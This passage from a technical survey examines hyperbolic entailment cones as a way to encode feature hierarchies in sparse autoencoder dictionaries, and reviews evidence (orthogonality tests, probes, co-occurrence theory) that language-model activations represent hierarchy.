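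2. Multiply all coordinates by 0.7, because the first stage leaves most points crowded against the edge.
3. Train the cones for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of ten pairs.

With $K = 0.1$, rescaling a point from norm 0.99 to 0.693 widens its cone's half-aperture from about 0.1° to 4.3°, which leaves room for child features.

### Which links to train on

Since containment is transitive, a list of immediate links should in theory be enough. In practice, the implied links are essential for training. Ganea and colleagues always trained on all the immediate links in WordNet and varied how many of the implied links they added. They then tested whether the model could tell other implied links from false ones, and obtained these F1 scores:

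| Implied links in training | 5 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.2% | 32.2% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 85.9% |
| 25% | 86.0% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 92.8% | 94.4% |

The test set had ten false pairs for each true one, so answering "yes" every time would score 17%. If the points had satisfied all the immediate links exactly, every implied link would have held too. The low scores in the first row therefore mean that many links were violated, that the cones contained many false children, or both. The procedure in the section on finding pairs ended by deleting links that others imply. Those links should be restored before fitting the cones, and the random negatives should not include them.

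Ganea and colleagues counted a pair as linked if its energy fell below the threshold that worked best on a validation set, so a pair could count as linked even if the child lay outside the parent's cone. Transitivity holds only for strict containment, so anyone placing features in cones should also report the share of pairs with zero energy, where the child lies inside the cone. Every true link in the test set followed from links in the training set. The experiment therefore shows that cones can complete a hierarchy whose immediate links are all known, which is much easier than finding a link that the known ones don't imply.

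### Choosing the dimension and the constant K

The WordNet experiment used 82,114 words and 661,127 links, so cones have already handled more items than a dictionary of 16,000 or 65,000 features contains. Going from five dimensions to ten raised the scores by between 1.6 and 5.8 points. For a dictionary, one can start with five dimensions and add more until the share of strictly satisfied links on the training list stops rising. The added coordinates are negligible next to decoder directions with thousands of entries.

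The size of Ganea and colleagues' central hole limits $K$ to about 0.1, and later work with images has used both 0.1 and 0.04. In the worked example, $K = 0.04$ would shrink the half-aperture of "animal" from 17.7° to 7.0°, and "dog" would have to lie within about 3° of the axis at its current norm. Small values suit wide hierarchies, where many children must stay apart, but they make features with several parents harder to place. The points adapt to $K$ during training, so comparing values of $K$ requires retraining the points for each one.

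### Points too close to the edge

A leaf such as "poodle" can be near the edge of the ball without causing problems, but a feature with many children cannot, because its cone there is too narrow to separate them. The useful diagnostic for crowding at the edge is therefore the distribution of norms among features that have children.

Rounding makes crowding worse, and double precision only extends the reach of the ball from a distance of about 17 to about 37. The coordinates of the Lorentz model, in which Le and colleagues trained their cones, have no edge. Write a point as $(x_0, \tilde{x})$, where $x_0$ is the first coordinate and $\tilde{x}$ the remaining ones, and define the product $\langle x, y\rangle = -x_0 y_0 + \tilde{x} \cdot \tilde{y}$. The exterior angle then becomes

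$$\cos\Xi(x, y) = \frac{y_0 + x_0\langle x, y\rangle}{\|\tilde{x}\|\sqrt{\langle x, y\rangle^2 - 1}}$$

This gives the same 11.1° for "animal" and "dog" as the formula in the ball.

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the Lorentz model because gradients do not vanish near an edge. However, calculations in this model can still lose accuracy far from the centre. For two nearby points at depth $d$ (their distance from the centre), the Lorentz product subtracts two numbers of about $e^{2d}/4$ to get a result close to −1. In single precision, the rounding error reaches 1 at a depth of about 9.

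One way to avoid the subtraction is to store each feature as a depth $\rho$ and a direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between parent $x$ and child $y$ as seen from the centre, hyperbolic trigonometry gives

$$\tan\Xi = \frac{\sin\theta}{e^{-\rho_x} - 2\cosh\rho_x \sin^2\frac{\theta}{2} - \dfrac{2\sinh\rho_x}{e^{2\rho_y} - 1}}$$

where a negative denominator means that $\Xi$ is more than 90°. A moderate dictionary should not need such depths at all. If many features drift beyond depth 9, the first suspects are a $K$ that is too small or a list of pairs that no arrangement can satisfy.

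### Cones that are too wide

The opposite failure is easier to miss because it makes the results look good. If parents move toward the origin until their cones are almost half-spaces, nearly every listed child lies in its parent's cone, but so do many unrelated features.

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, studied MERU and HyCoCLIP, two models that place images and captions in hyperbolic space and train a caption's cone to contain the matching image. In both, the caption cones had reached the maximum half-aperture of 90°, so a low rate of violations is "near-trivial containment, not learned order". When Kim et al. tightened the training threshold, violations measured at the exact cone boundary still reached only 1.17% in one model size and 0.78% in another, and the geometry did not change.

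Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models*, attribute part of the problem to training only on true pairs, which doesn't penalise unrelated points for being in a cone. Ganea and colleagues' loss includes negatives, but they give incomplete protection. Most random negatives are easy to tell apart, such as "dog" and "errors in computer code", and the loss is flat for negatives deep inside a cone, so it doesn't push them out.

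Anyone who fits cones to a dictionary should therefore report the parents' half-apertures and how often features not listed as a parent's children fall inside its cone. These should include close relatives, such as breeds of horse tested against the "dog" cone. Comparing true pairs with shuffled ones is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues point out that a difference between the two shows that the pairing matters, but could also arise if paired points merely lie in similar directions.

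### Links that absorption has removed

The list omits absorbed pairs because they fail the coverage test. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that an optimal sparse dictionary must meet, and concludes that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". If that is right, training the SAE for longer will not fix these omissions.

If a true pair is missing from the list, cone training can draw it as a random negative and wrongly push the child out of the parent's cone. Suppose that "animal" has 200 listed children in a dictionary of 16,000 features, and that half of the negatives replace the child. The missing pair of "animal" and "dog" then comes up as a negative about once every 16 epochs, or a dozen times in 200 epochs, while a listed pair comes up 200 times as a positive. The wrong pressure is weak, but it grows with the number of listed children,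 so it affects the broadest parents most.

The remedy is a third category for pairs that are neither positive nor negative. It should hold every pair that fails the coverage test but has well-aligned decoder directions, until a probe has settled whether the pair is positive or negative. After training, unlisted pairs with zero energy are also worth checking. If twenty breeds of dog lie in the "animal" cone and "dog" lies near their common axis, the fit suggests a link that the firing counts missed. Ganea and colleagues' results give little evidence of how often such suggestions would be right, because they never withheld an immediate link from training.

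### Features with several parents

WordNet is also a poor test for features with several parents. Subtracting the implied links from the total leaves 82,650 immediate links for 82,114 words, or almost exactly one parent per word. In Grandien and colleagues' image dictionaries, features averaged between 1.5 and 3.2 parents wherever the method allowed more than one.

A child of two parents must lie where their cones overlap, and cones of the standard shape overlap only if the parents' directions are close enough. "Animal" and "starts with P" both have norm 0.3 and are 14° apart, so a child whose direction is halfway between theirs lies in both cones if its norm is at least 0.52. If the parents were more than 19.1° apart, their cones would not overlap and no point could be a child of both.

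Unrelated parents should point in very different directions. For two perpendicular parents of equal norm to share a child, each parent's shadow must reach 45° from its axis. With $K = 0.1$, this requires a norm of at most about 0.12, just outside the hole, where half-apertures exceed 55°. If many features in a dictionary have unrelated parents, those parents would therefore have to move inward, which would produce the overly wide cones described above even if the list of pairs were perfect.

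Using several balls might avoid this. *PHyCLIP* (Yoshikawa and Matsubara, 2025), a model of images and captions, gives every item a point in each of several hyperbolic spaces, which have their own cones. In a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, one ball could order features by meaning and another by spelling, and "poodle" would have a place in both. A person or a training procedure would have to assign each link to a ball.

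### Cones that depend on relative depth

Luo and colleagues propose a different shape of cone. They start from a conflict in models of images and captions, which usually pull a matching pair together by reducing the hyperbolic distance between them. For two points with depths $\rho_p$ and $\rho_q$ and an angle $\theta$ between them at the centre, that distance $\delta$ satisfies

$$\cosh\delta = \cosh(\rho_q - \rho_p) + \sinh\rho_p \sinh\rho_q\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

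The first term is smallest when parent and child are at the same depth, but in a hierarchy the child must be deeper. Starting cone training from Poincaré embeddings leads to the same conflict, because their loss also pulls parent and child towards the same depth.

Luo and colleagues therefore compare meanings by the angle alone and leave depth for the order. In their rule, $q$ is a special case of $p$ when

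$$\rho_q - \rho_p \geq \frac{\theta}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The further the child's direction departs from the parent's, the deeper the child has to be. Transitivity has a short proof: along a chain of links, the differences in depth add up, while the angle from the first point to the last is at most the sum of the angles in between. The width of the cone no longer depends on how close the parent is to the centre, so moving parent and child inward together gains nothing.

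The rule gives an exact answer for several parents. In a given direction $u$, a child of the parents $p_1, \dots, p_k$ needs a depth of at least

$$\rho_{\min}(u) = \max_i \left(\rho_{p_i} + \frac{\theta(p_i, u)}{\beta}\right)$$

For two parents at the same depth $\rho$ with an angle $\Theta$ between them, the best direction is halfway, and the least possible depth is

$$\rho + \frac{\Theta}{2\beta}$$

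For example, let $\beta = 0.12$, with angles in radians. "Animal" and "starts with P" both have depth 0.62 and are 14° apart, so a common child needs a depth of 1.64, or norm 0.67. If the two parents were perpendicular, the child would need a depth of about 7.2. With four mutually perpendicular parents, the best direction for the child is 60° from each, and the required depth rises to about 9.3. Under this rule, unrelated parents can always share a child, though it may have to lie very deep.

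A drawback is that any two cones overlap. Every point that is at least $\pi/\beta$ deeper than a parent lies in that parent's cone, whatever its direction. Order embeddings have the same weakness, though here it appears only at some depth. In the worked example, $\beta = 0.12$ correctly places "dog" in the "animal" cone and leaves "pine" out. But "poodle" lies only 4° from "pine" and is much deeper, so it counts as a kind of pine. Any $\beta$ that fixes this also loses the link from "animal" to "dog", so the points would have to move.

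The evidence for the rule comes from models trained on 10.3 million images with captions. Luo and colleagues kept the rest of the training fixed and changed only the part that enforces the order:

| Order enforced by | ImageNet accuracy | Hierarchical error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative-depth cones | 41.54% | 3.62 |
| Nothing | 40.27% | 3.74 |
| Standard entailment cones | 38.12% | 3.79 |

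The second measure uses the WordNet hierarchy to judge how far wrong labels are from the right ones. The paper's own cones help a little, but the standard cones do worse than no cones at all on both measures. These models have to match images to captions while also learning an order. A frozen dictionary has no matching to do, so the result does not carry over to it directly, but it is a reason for caution about adding a cone loss to SAE training.

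### Hyperbolic representations tested on other data

Concept bottleneck models are the nearest relative of an SAE with cones. Such a model first scores an image on a list of named concepts and then predicts the image's class from those scores alone. Uyterlinde and colleagues take HyCoCLIP as it is, ask a language model for visual attributes of each class, and place the attributes and the images in the same hyperbolic space. The score of concept $i$ on an image is

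$$a_i = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\Xi_i}{\psi_i}\right)$$

where $\Xi_i$ is the exterior angle from the concept to the image and $\psi_i$ is the concept's half-aperture. With $\eta = 1$, the score is zero outside the cone and rises to 1 on the axis. It plays the part of a feature's strength in an SAE. If an input lay at the position of "poodle" in the worked example, "dog" would have a strength of 0.31 and "animal" one of 0.37. Both would fire, as a hierarchy requires.

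The method improved accuracy most when predictions could use only a few concepts. With about ten concepts per ImageNet prediction, its accuracy was 34.6%, against 15.5% for cosine scores from the same underlying model. Without a limit, the accuracies were 58.1% and 57.9%. Switching off a concept also switches off everything in its cone, and this corrected 19% more wrong predictions than the flat method did. WordNet could not have supplied all the links between concepts, since it contains only 101 of the 613 concepts for one of the datasets.

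The scores are not always hierarchically consistent, although Uyterlinde and colleagues describe them as consistent by construction. They measured how often a concept's parent was active when the concept was. On a dataset of scenes, this share was 84% with $\eta = 1.5$ and 17% with $\eta = 1.2$, compared with 63% and 8% for the flat method. When $\eta$ is above 1, a concept can be active outside its cone, where transitivity does not guarantee that its parent is active too. The learned cones also need not nest exactly.

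The cones were also wide. With the settings used, the half-aperture reaches 90° at a norm of 0.253. Concepts with norms below 0.27, about a fifth of the list, are discarded as too generic, but a concept just above that cut-off still has a half-aperture of about 70°. Kim and colleagues found saturated cones in the underlying model, among others, so the gains in accuracy may come more from the new scoring rule than from a learned order.

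*Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024) retrains encoder models, which turn a text into a vector, so that their outputs form a hierarchy in a Poincaré ball. It uses no dictionary or cones. One loss groups related items, and a "centripetal" loss moves the more general ones towards the centre. The size of the ball depends on the number of dimensions, since vectors with more entries tend to be longer. Because retraining changes the model, the result cannot be used to determine what order the original activations contained.

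Another idea, so far only a suggestion, is to build the geometry into a variational SAE, in which the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes and training penalises departures from a prior chosen in advance. The prior could be a distribution on the Poincaré ball, so that codes would spread out like a tree. This would need to be reconciled with sparsity, because an SAE's code is a long list of mostly zeros, while a point in a ball is a short list with no zeros. A prior on codes also affects where tokens land, but does not by itself arrange the features into parents and children.

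Hyperbolic residual quantization is closer to an SAE in one respect, since it describes a vector with several entries from a learned codebook. Much like matching pursuit, it picks the nearest entry, subtracts it, and describes the remainder with the next level's entries, but it uses hyperbolic distance and subtraction. Each level contributes exactly one entry, so the code is a single path from general to specific, while a token about a French poodle breeder needs several such paths.

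### What a cone-based autoencoder would have to solve

The main obstacle is reconstruction. An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding decoder directions, and the order of addition makes no difference. Hyperbolic space has an operation that resembles addition, called Möbius addition, but its result depends on the order:

$$(0.6,\, 0) \oplus (0,\, 0.6) \approx (0.72,\, 0.34) \qquad\qquad (0,\, 0.6) \oplus (0.6,\, 0) \approx (0.34,\, 0.72)$$

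The two sums point almost 40° apart. Dozens of active features would give a vast number of possible sums, with no reason to prefer any of them. One could instead convert each point to an ordinary vector at the centre, add the vectors, and convert the result back, but that addition is Euclidean, so the cones would not help with the reconstruction.

Superposition is a second difficulty, because if the encoder turned each activation into one point in the ball, that point would have to lie in the cones of all the features active on the token. Those features are mostly unrelated, and standard cones at moderate depth rarely overlap. The concept bottleneck model avoids this problem partly because its cones are so wide. A cone-based SAE might need a separate point for each group of related features, and it would have to find the groups during training.

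Activation length is also a problem, because the standard map from ordinary space to hyperbolic space turns a vector's length into depth. Doubling an activation's length doubles its depth. Greater depth in a cone means that a concept is more specific, but a longer activation in an SAE often means that the concept is more strongly present. A token with a strong "animal" component would therefore look like a token about some particular animal. Large activations would also end up at the edge of the ball, since a vector of length 20 is mapped to a point whose norm rounds to 1 in single precision. The encoder would have to learn depth separately from length, much as Luo and colleagues separate depth from angle.

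The sparsity penalty would still favour absorption. If the "dog" cone lies inside the "animal" cone, both features fire on every dog token and both add to the penalty. Moving "dog" out of the cone and adding the animal direction to its decoder would remove one feature's contribution to the penalty. The loss would need a term that penalises this change, such as the nested reconstruction term of a Matryoshka SAE.

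A less ambitious design would keep the flat decoder and use the cones only as a gate. Each feature would have a decoder direction and a point in the ball, and a child could fire only to the extent that the features whose cones contain it were also firing. This would extend the gate of Tree SAE to features with several parents, and the links could change gradually during training as the points moved. Unrelated parents that share a child would still need wide cones, and a misplaced point could stop a useful feature from firing, which cannot happen if one fits the cones after training the autoencoder.

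## Evidence for hierarchy in the directions of language-model activations

Fitting cones to a dictionary makes most sense if the language model itself represents a hierarchy. Otherwise, the cones only reproduce an order taken from WordNet or chosen by whoever built the list of pairs.

The claim that a language model "holds a hierarchy" can mean three things. The hierarchy may be decodable, so that a probe can learn to tell from the model's vectors that a dog is an animal. It may shape the geometry, so that the vectors for general and specific concepts are related in a regular way. Or the model may rely on it, so that removing that structure from the activations would make its answers worse. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others. All the work below looks for hierarchy in Euclidean space.

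### How a concept becomes a vector

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token. The final layer turns the text $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has a vector $\gamma(y)$ of its own, its unembedding, and the probability of that token is proportional to

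$$\exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

In this setting, a concept is a set of tokens. The concept "animal" contains tokens such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". Hierarchy again means that one set contains another.

Adding the vector for "animal" to $\lambda(x)$ should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two of them. If it favoured "dog" over "cat", it would be partly a vector for dogs. Let $\ell$ be the animal vector and $g(y)$ the unembedding of $y$ in suitable coordinates. Adding $\ell$ changes the log-odds between "dog" and "cat" by $\ell \cdot (g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{cat}))$, so this quantity must be zero. The same holds for every pair of animal words, so their unembeddings all have the same dot product with $\ell$. By the same argument, the unembeddings of all other words share a second value, and shifting the origin makes that value zero.

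This gives the vector a natural length as well as a direction. Park and colleagues scale the vector $\ell_w$ of a concept $w$ so that

$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \|\ell_w\|^2 & \text{if } y \text{ belongs to } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

### The step from parent to child

Their main theorem concerns a concept $z$ that is a special case of $w$:

$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

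The step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. With "animal" and "dog", the proof runs as follows:

1. The difference $\ell_{\text{dog}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$ has one dot product with all dog words and another with all other animal words. Adding it changes the odds between dogs and other animals, but not the odds within either group.
2. The difference therefore represents the contrast between dogs and other animals.
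3. Adding the animal vector must not affect this contrast, which only concerns the kind of animal. In the inner product that Park and colleagues use, vectors that do not affect each other's concepts are perpendicular.

Similar arguments show that "bird" minus "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal", and that the step from "organism" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird".

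The absorbed decoder directions of "animal", "dog" and "poodle" in the first section ($\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{p}$) have this form. Park and colleagues conclude from this structure that SAE features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would point in similar directions and be hard to separate, whereas features for "animal" and the steps from it to "mammal" and "bird" would separate cleanly. In the example, the second kind of dictionary consists of $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ and has no absorption.

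By Pythagoras, the theorem also implies that

$$\|\ell_z\|^2 = \|\ell_w\|^2 + \|\ell_z - \ell_w\|^2$$

so a child's vector is always longer than its parent's. The lengths record which concept is more general, and this is the information that an SAE discards when it treats a feature as only a direction.

### Which angles to measure

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. Stretching the space of unembeddings in some direction and shrinking the space of text vectors to match changes the angles between unembeddings but leaves every probability unchanged. The ordinary angles therefore have no special status.

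Park and colleagues choose coordinates by whitening:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

Whitening subtracts the average unembedding from each token's unembedding and rescales the results so that they vary equally in all directions across the vocabulary. Without whitening, the steps from parent to child in the tested model were not perpendicular to the parents.

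The theorem has limited use for SAEs because its whitening uses the unembeddings, which belong to the model's output, while SAEs usually work on earlier layers. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of those layers as an open question. Researchers have no established way to choose the coordinates in which to measure angles between decoder directions.

### The WordNet tests

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemma-2B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They collected all the words below each WordNet entry and kept the entries with at least 50 of these words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

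They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and then projected the remaining words onto it. In units of $\|\ell_w\|^2$, the theory predicts a projection of 1 for words in the concept and 0 for random words, and the average projections were close to these values. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the average for the held-out words fell to about 0. A vector fitted to an arbitrary set of words does not generalize to new members of the set, so the original result shows that WordNet's categories can each be decoded from a single direction.

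The next test added a vector for a contrast between two parent concepts and measured how the log-odds changed, both for that contrast and for a contrast below it:

| Vector added | Odds measured | Change in log-odds (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | plant words against animal words | 5.13 ± 1.17 |
| plant → animal | mammal words against reptile words | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | fluid words against solid words | 9.83 ± 1.11 |
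| fluid → solid | crystal words against food words | 0.38 ± 1.54 |

The contrasts lower in the hierarchy hardly change on average, but they do change for individual pairs of words. A shift of one standard deviation, 1.22, changes the odds between a mammal word and a reptile word by a factor of more than 3. The mean shift for plants against animals changes the odds by a factor of about 170.

The change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with a difference of two unembeddings, so it is the same for every text. The table therefore shows how such a vector would affect the output layer's predictions. It does not show whether the earlier layers ever produce such a vector, so it does not test whether the model relies on the hierarchy.

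### How much of the orthogonality comes for free

To test the theorem, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between its child's vector and its own. The values were close to 0, as the theorem predicts. But most pairs of vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the result is weak evidence without controls.

One control replaced the parent with a random concept, and the cosines moved far from 0. This is weak evidence for hierarchy, because if a random vector $\mathbf{r}$ is perpendicular to the child's vector $\mathbf{c}$ and equally long, the cosine between $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{r}$ is already −0.71. The control shows only that a child resembles its parent more than it resembles a random concept.

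Shuffling the unembeddings was more revealing, because the cosines stayed close to 0 even though the words no longer shared a meaning. This happens because the child's words are also among the parent's. Suppose each concept's vector is the average of its word vectors, which are perpendicular and have length 1, and the parent has $N$ words. The dot product of the parent's average with the child's is then $1/N$, which is also the squared length of the parent's average. The difference between the two averages is therefore perpendicular to the parent's average, whatever the words are.

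To remove this effect, Park and colleagues re-estimated each vector from its own random sample of 70% of the words, so that the child's sample no longer lay inside the parent's. The shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to 0. The averaging model gives similar values for shuffled words, −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. The real cosines stay near 0 because any two large samples of animal words have nearly the same average.

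The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* presses the objection further. Take a vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions. Whitening makes all six vectors perpendicular, say with length 1. Now invent a category "blegg" for the first three tokens, $\mathbf{t}_1$ to $\mathbf{t}_3$, and a subcategory "lant" for the first alone. In Park and colleagues' scaling, "blegg" is $(\mathbf{t}_1 + \mathbf{t}_2 + \mathbf{t}_3)/3$ and "lant" is $\mathbf{t}_1$, and

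$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, so this equation fails, but the argument does not depend on that mistake. Every invented hierarchy passes the test when there are as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be exactly orthogonal, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about 0.02.

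The post's experiments used the original code on other inputs. Words for joy were perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories of random objects and untrained unembeddings both produced the same pictures as animals did.

The objection holds for the pictures and for any argument based only on right angles. It does not explain the results on held-out words or the real cosines in the 70% test, because shuffled vectors reproduce neither. Park and colleagues also found that siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors, a pattern that disappears under shuffling. There is therefore solid evidence that words in a category share a component and that narrower categories add components of their own. This geometry supports a hierarchy but does not show that the model uses it.

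### Probes for depth and distance

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model relies on the hierarchy in its activations, using problems that require it to work with a hierarchy as it answers. Each prompt contains a drawing of a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asks for the shortest path from one node to another, or through three nodes in order. The main set has 1,000 problems on trees with one or two levels below the root.

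They record the activations on the node numbers in the model's final answer, reduce them to their ten main directions of variation, and fit two linear probes. The distance probe looks for a matrix $B$ such that

$$\|B x_i - B x_j\| \approx \text{number of links between nodes } i \text{ and } j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the reduced activations. It maps them into at most five dimensions. The depth probe looks for a single direction that gives a node's distance from the root. The models were three sizes of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and three ordinary chat versions of Qwen. Each probe score below comes from the model's best layer:

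| Model | Paths entirely correct | Squared error of distance | Correlation for depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

In the best model, the distance probe was typically off by about 0.6 links and did much better than the same probe on shuffled nodes. Depth was only moderately decodable anywhere. The distance probe also transferred well to trees with three or four levels, but the correlation for depth dropped to 0.2–0.3. Both probes did better on problems the model had solved, which Dawes and colleagues take as a sign that the model uses the structure.

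Much of this pattern could also arise if the probe reads only each node's position in the written answer. On a shortest path, the number of links between two nodes equals the number of places between them in the answer, so such a probe would get every distance right on a correct path between two nodes. It would do equally well on deeper trees and would fail when the model writes a wrong path. The shuffled-node baseline does not rule out this simpler explanation, because shuffling also destroys the match between position and distance. Paths that double back to an earlier node could separate the two explanations, but the main scores pool them with the other paths.

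### Removing the hierarchical subspace

Dawes and colleagues tested whether the model depends on this information by removing it. On every forward pass, they deleted the part of one layer's activation that lay in the five dimensions of the distance probe and the one dimension of the depth probe. In the 14B reasoning model, accuracy on previously solved problems fell about as much as when they deleted the six main directions of its whole chain of thought. Deleting the six main directions of the node activations lowered accuracy somewhat more.

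The second comparison points to a problem with the control. The probes can only choose from the ten main directions of the node activations, which hold about 90% of the variance, and deleting six dimensions out of those ten is a severe intervention whatever they encode. Another baseline, a random subspace of the full activation, contains almost none of that variance. Random six-dimensional subspaces inside the same ten directions would be a fairer control. When Dawes and colleagues gave the probes 50 directions to choose from, the probes became more accurate, but removing what they found affected the output much less, as one would expect if the damage came largely from lost variance.

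The results on ordinary problems are weaker. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a language model judged which earlier steps each step in a solution depended on. These judgments gave one DAG per solution, for 400 solutions per model. In the 14B reasoning model, the correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. Later steps tend to be deeper, so position may again contribute to the depth correlation.

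Removing the distance subspace lowered that model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on problems it had solved before, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace. The chat model's accuracy fell by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a random subspace, but Dawes and colleagues regard this as a sign of fragility, not of a stronger hierarchy. On the HiBench benchmark's questions about common ancestors in trees, the intervention made more correct answers wrong than a random one did, but it also made more wrong answers correct, and overall accuracy stayed at 40%. The researchers call the evidence outside the tree task exploratory and say they cannot exclude other causes.

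Even a clean result here would apply only to trees given in the prompt. The model might represent a numbered tree when it needs one without having a stored hierarchy that places "dog" below "animal".

### A taxonomy from frozen retrieval embeddings

In *Peeling the Matryoshka*, Kim and Joe (2026) look for this kind of stored order. They use embedding models for search, trained so that the first 64 entries of a vector, the first 128, and so on can each be used alone. Matryoshka SAEs apply the same idea to the features of a dictionary. Kim and Joe hypothesize that the early entries hold broad categories and the later ones hold finer distinctions.

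For three such models, Kim and Joe checked how many of a concept's ten nearest neighbours shared its label in a reference taxonomy. Short prefixes did better than the same number of random entries, and better than the last entries. This shows that the early entries carry more information about the taxonomy, but not quite that broad categories come first, because training pushes useful information of every kind to the front and the main comparison uses the narrowest labels. In a further analysis, labels explained more of the variance at deeper levels. Kim and Joe warn against comparing these figures across levels, because the number of labels also grows with depth, on Wikipedia from 33 at the top level to 7,124 at the bottom.

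They then trained a probe with about 98,000 parameters on the frozen vectors. It maps each 768-dimensional embedding to 128 non-negative numbers and is trained with the order-embedding loss, which penalises pairs that violate the order. An algorithm picks the tree with the smallest total violation, then adds further links with low violation so a concept can have several parents.

| Taxonomy | Concepts | Levels | Training links | Graph F1 |
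|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia categories | 8,033 | 3 | 80% of the taxonomy | 0.885 |
| arXiv subjects | 61 | 2 | none, probe from Wikipedia | 0.931 |

Graph F1 compares the neighbourhoods of matched concepts in the two graphs and does not require the same links. The Wikipedia taxonomy has 14,673 links, while the method builds a tree of about 8,000 and may add up to 15,000 more. If it adds all 15,000, more than a third of its links must be wrong. OLLM, which fine-tunes a language model on documents, scored 0.644 and 0.633, but it also has to discover the concepts, so Kim and Joe cite it only as a reference point.

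The arXiv result is more interesting because the probe had seen no links from that taxonomy. Some information about generality in the embeddings carries over from one subject area to another, though 61 categories are a small test. The result supports only the claim that the relation can be decoded from the embeddings, since the probe learned the relation's direction from thousands of labelled links. Search embeddings also differ from the activations of a model that generates text.

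### Geometry from word statistics

If hierarchy shapes the geometry of these vectors, something in training must put it there. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that the statistics of word pairs are enough. For words $i$ and $j$, let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be their frequencies and $P_{ij}$ the probability that they occur near each other. Their measure of co-occurrence is

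$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

It is zero if the words are independent and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Word2vec, an early method that gives each word a single vector, chooses vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce $M$.

Their central assumption is that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the number of links $d$ between the two words in WordNet, and that it falls as $d$ grows. On English Wikipedia, the average does fall, roughly as $1.97\,e^{-1.235d}$. The rest is a matter of finding the eigenvectors of $M$, which are the main directions along which the word vectors vary. The proof has three parts:

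1. Swapping the two branches below any node of a regular tree leaves all distances the same. Each eigenvector can therefore be one of two kinds: constant across each level of the tree, or opposite in sign on the two branches below some node.
2. All entries of $M$ are positive, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign everywhere.
3. The matrix that describes a split high in the tree contains the matrix for a lower split as one corner. By a standard theorem on eigenvalues, the leading eigenvalue of the higher split is at least as large.

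The vectors therefore separate broad categories along their strongest directions and narrow ones along weaker directions. Consider a tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted curve, the leading eigenvalues come to:

| Pattern over the seven words | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| same sign on all words | 3.47 |
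| plants against animals | 2.71 |
| flower against tree | 1.80 |
| bird against fish | 1.80 |

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on binary trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each root. They measured how much the leading directions of the real vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. Word2vec vectors and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B matched the predictions much better than shuffled words did for many roots, including "organism" and "cognition".

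They also repeated Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, and random parents again gave very different values. A formula with two constants therefore reproduces the pattern without any information about how a language model computes its output.

The theory is exact only for word2vec and regular trees, and nobody has extended it to the training of transformers. The tests leave out words with several senses and keep only one parent when WordNet gives a word several, so they provide no evidence about DAGs in which a node has more than one parent.

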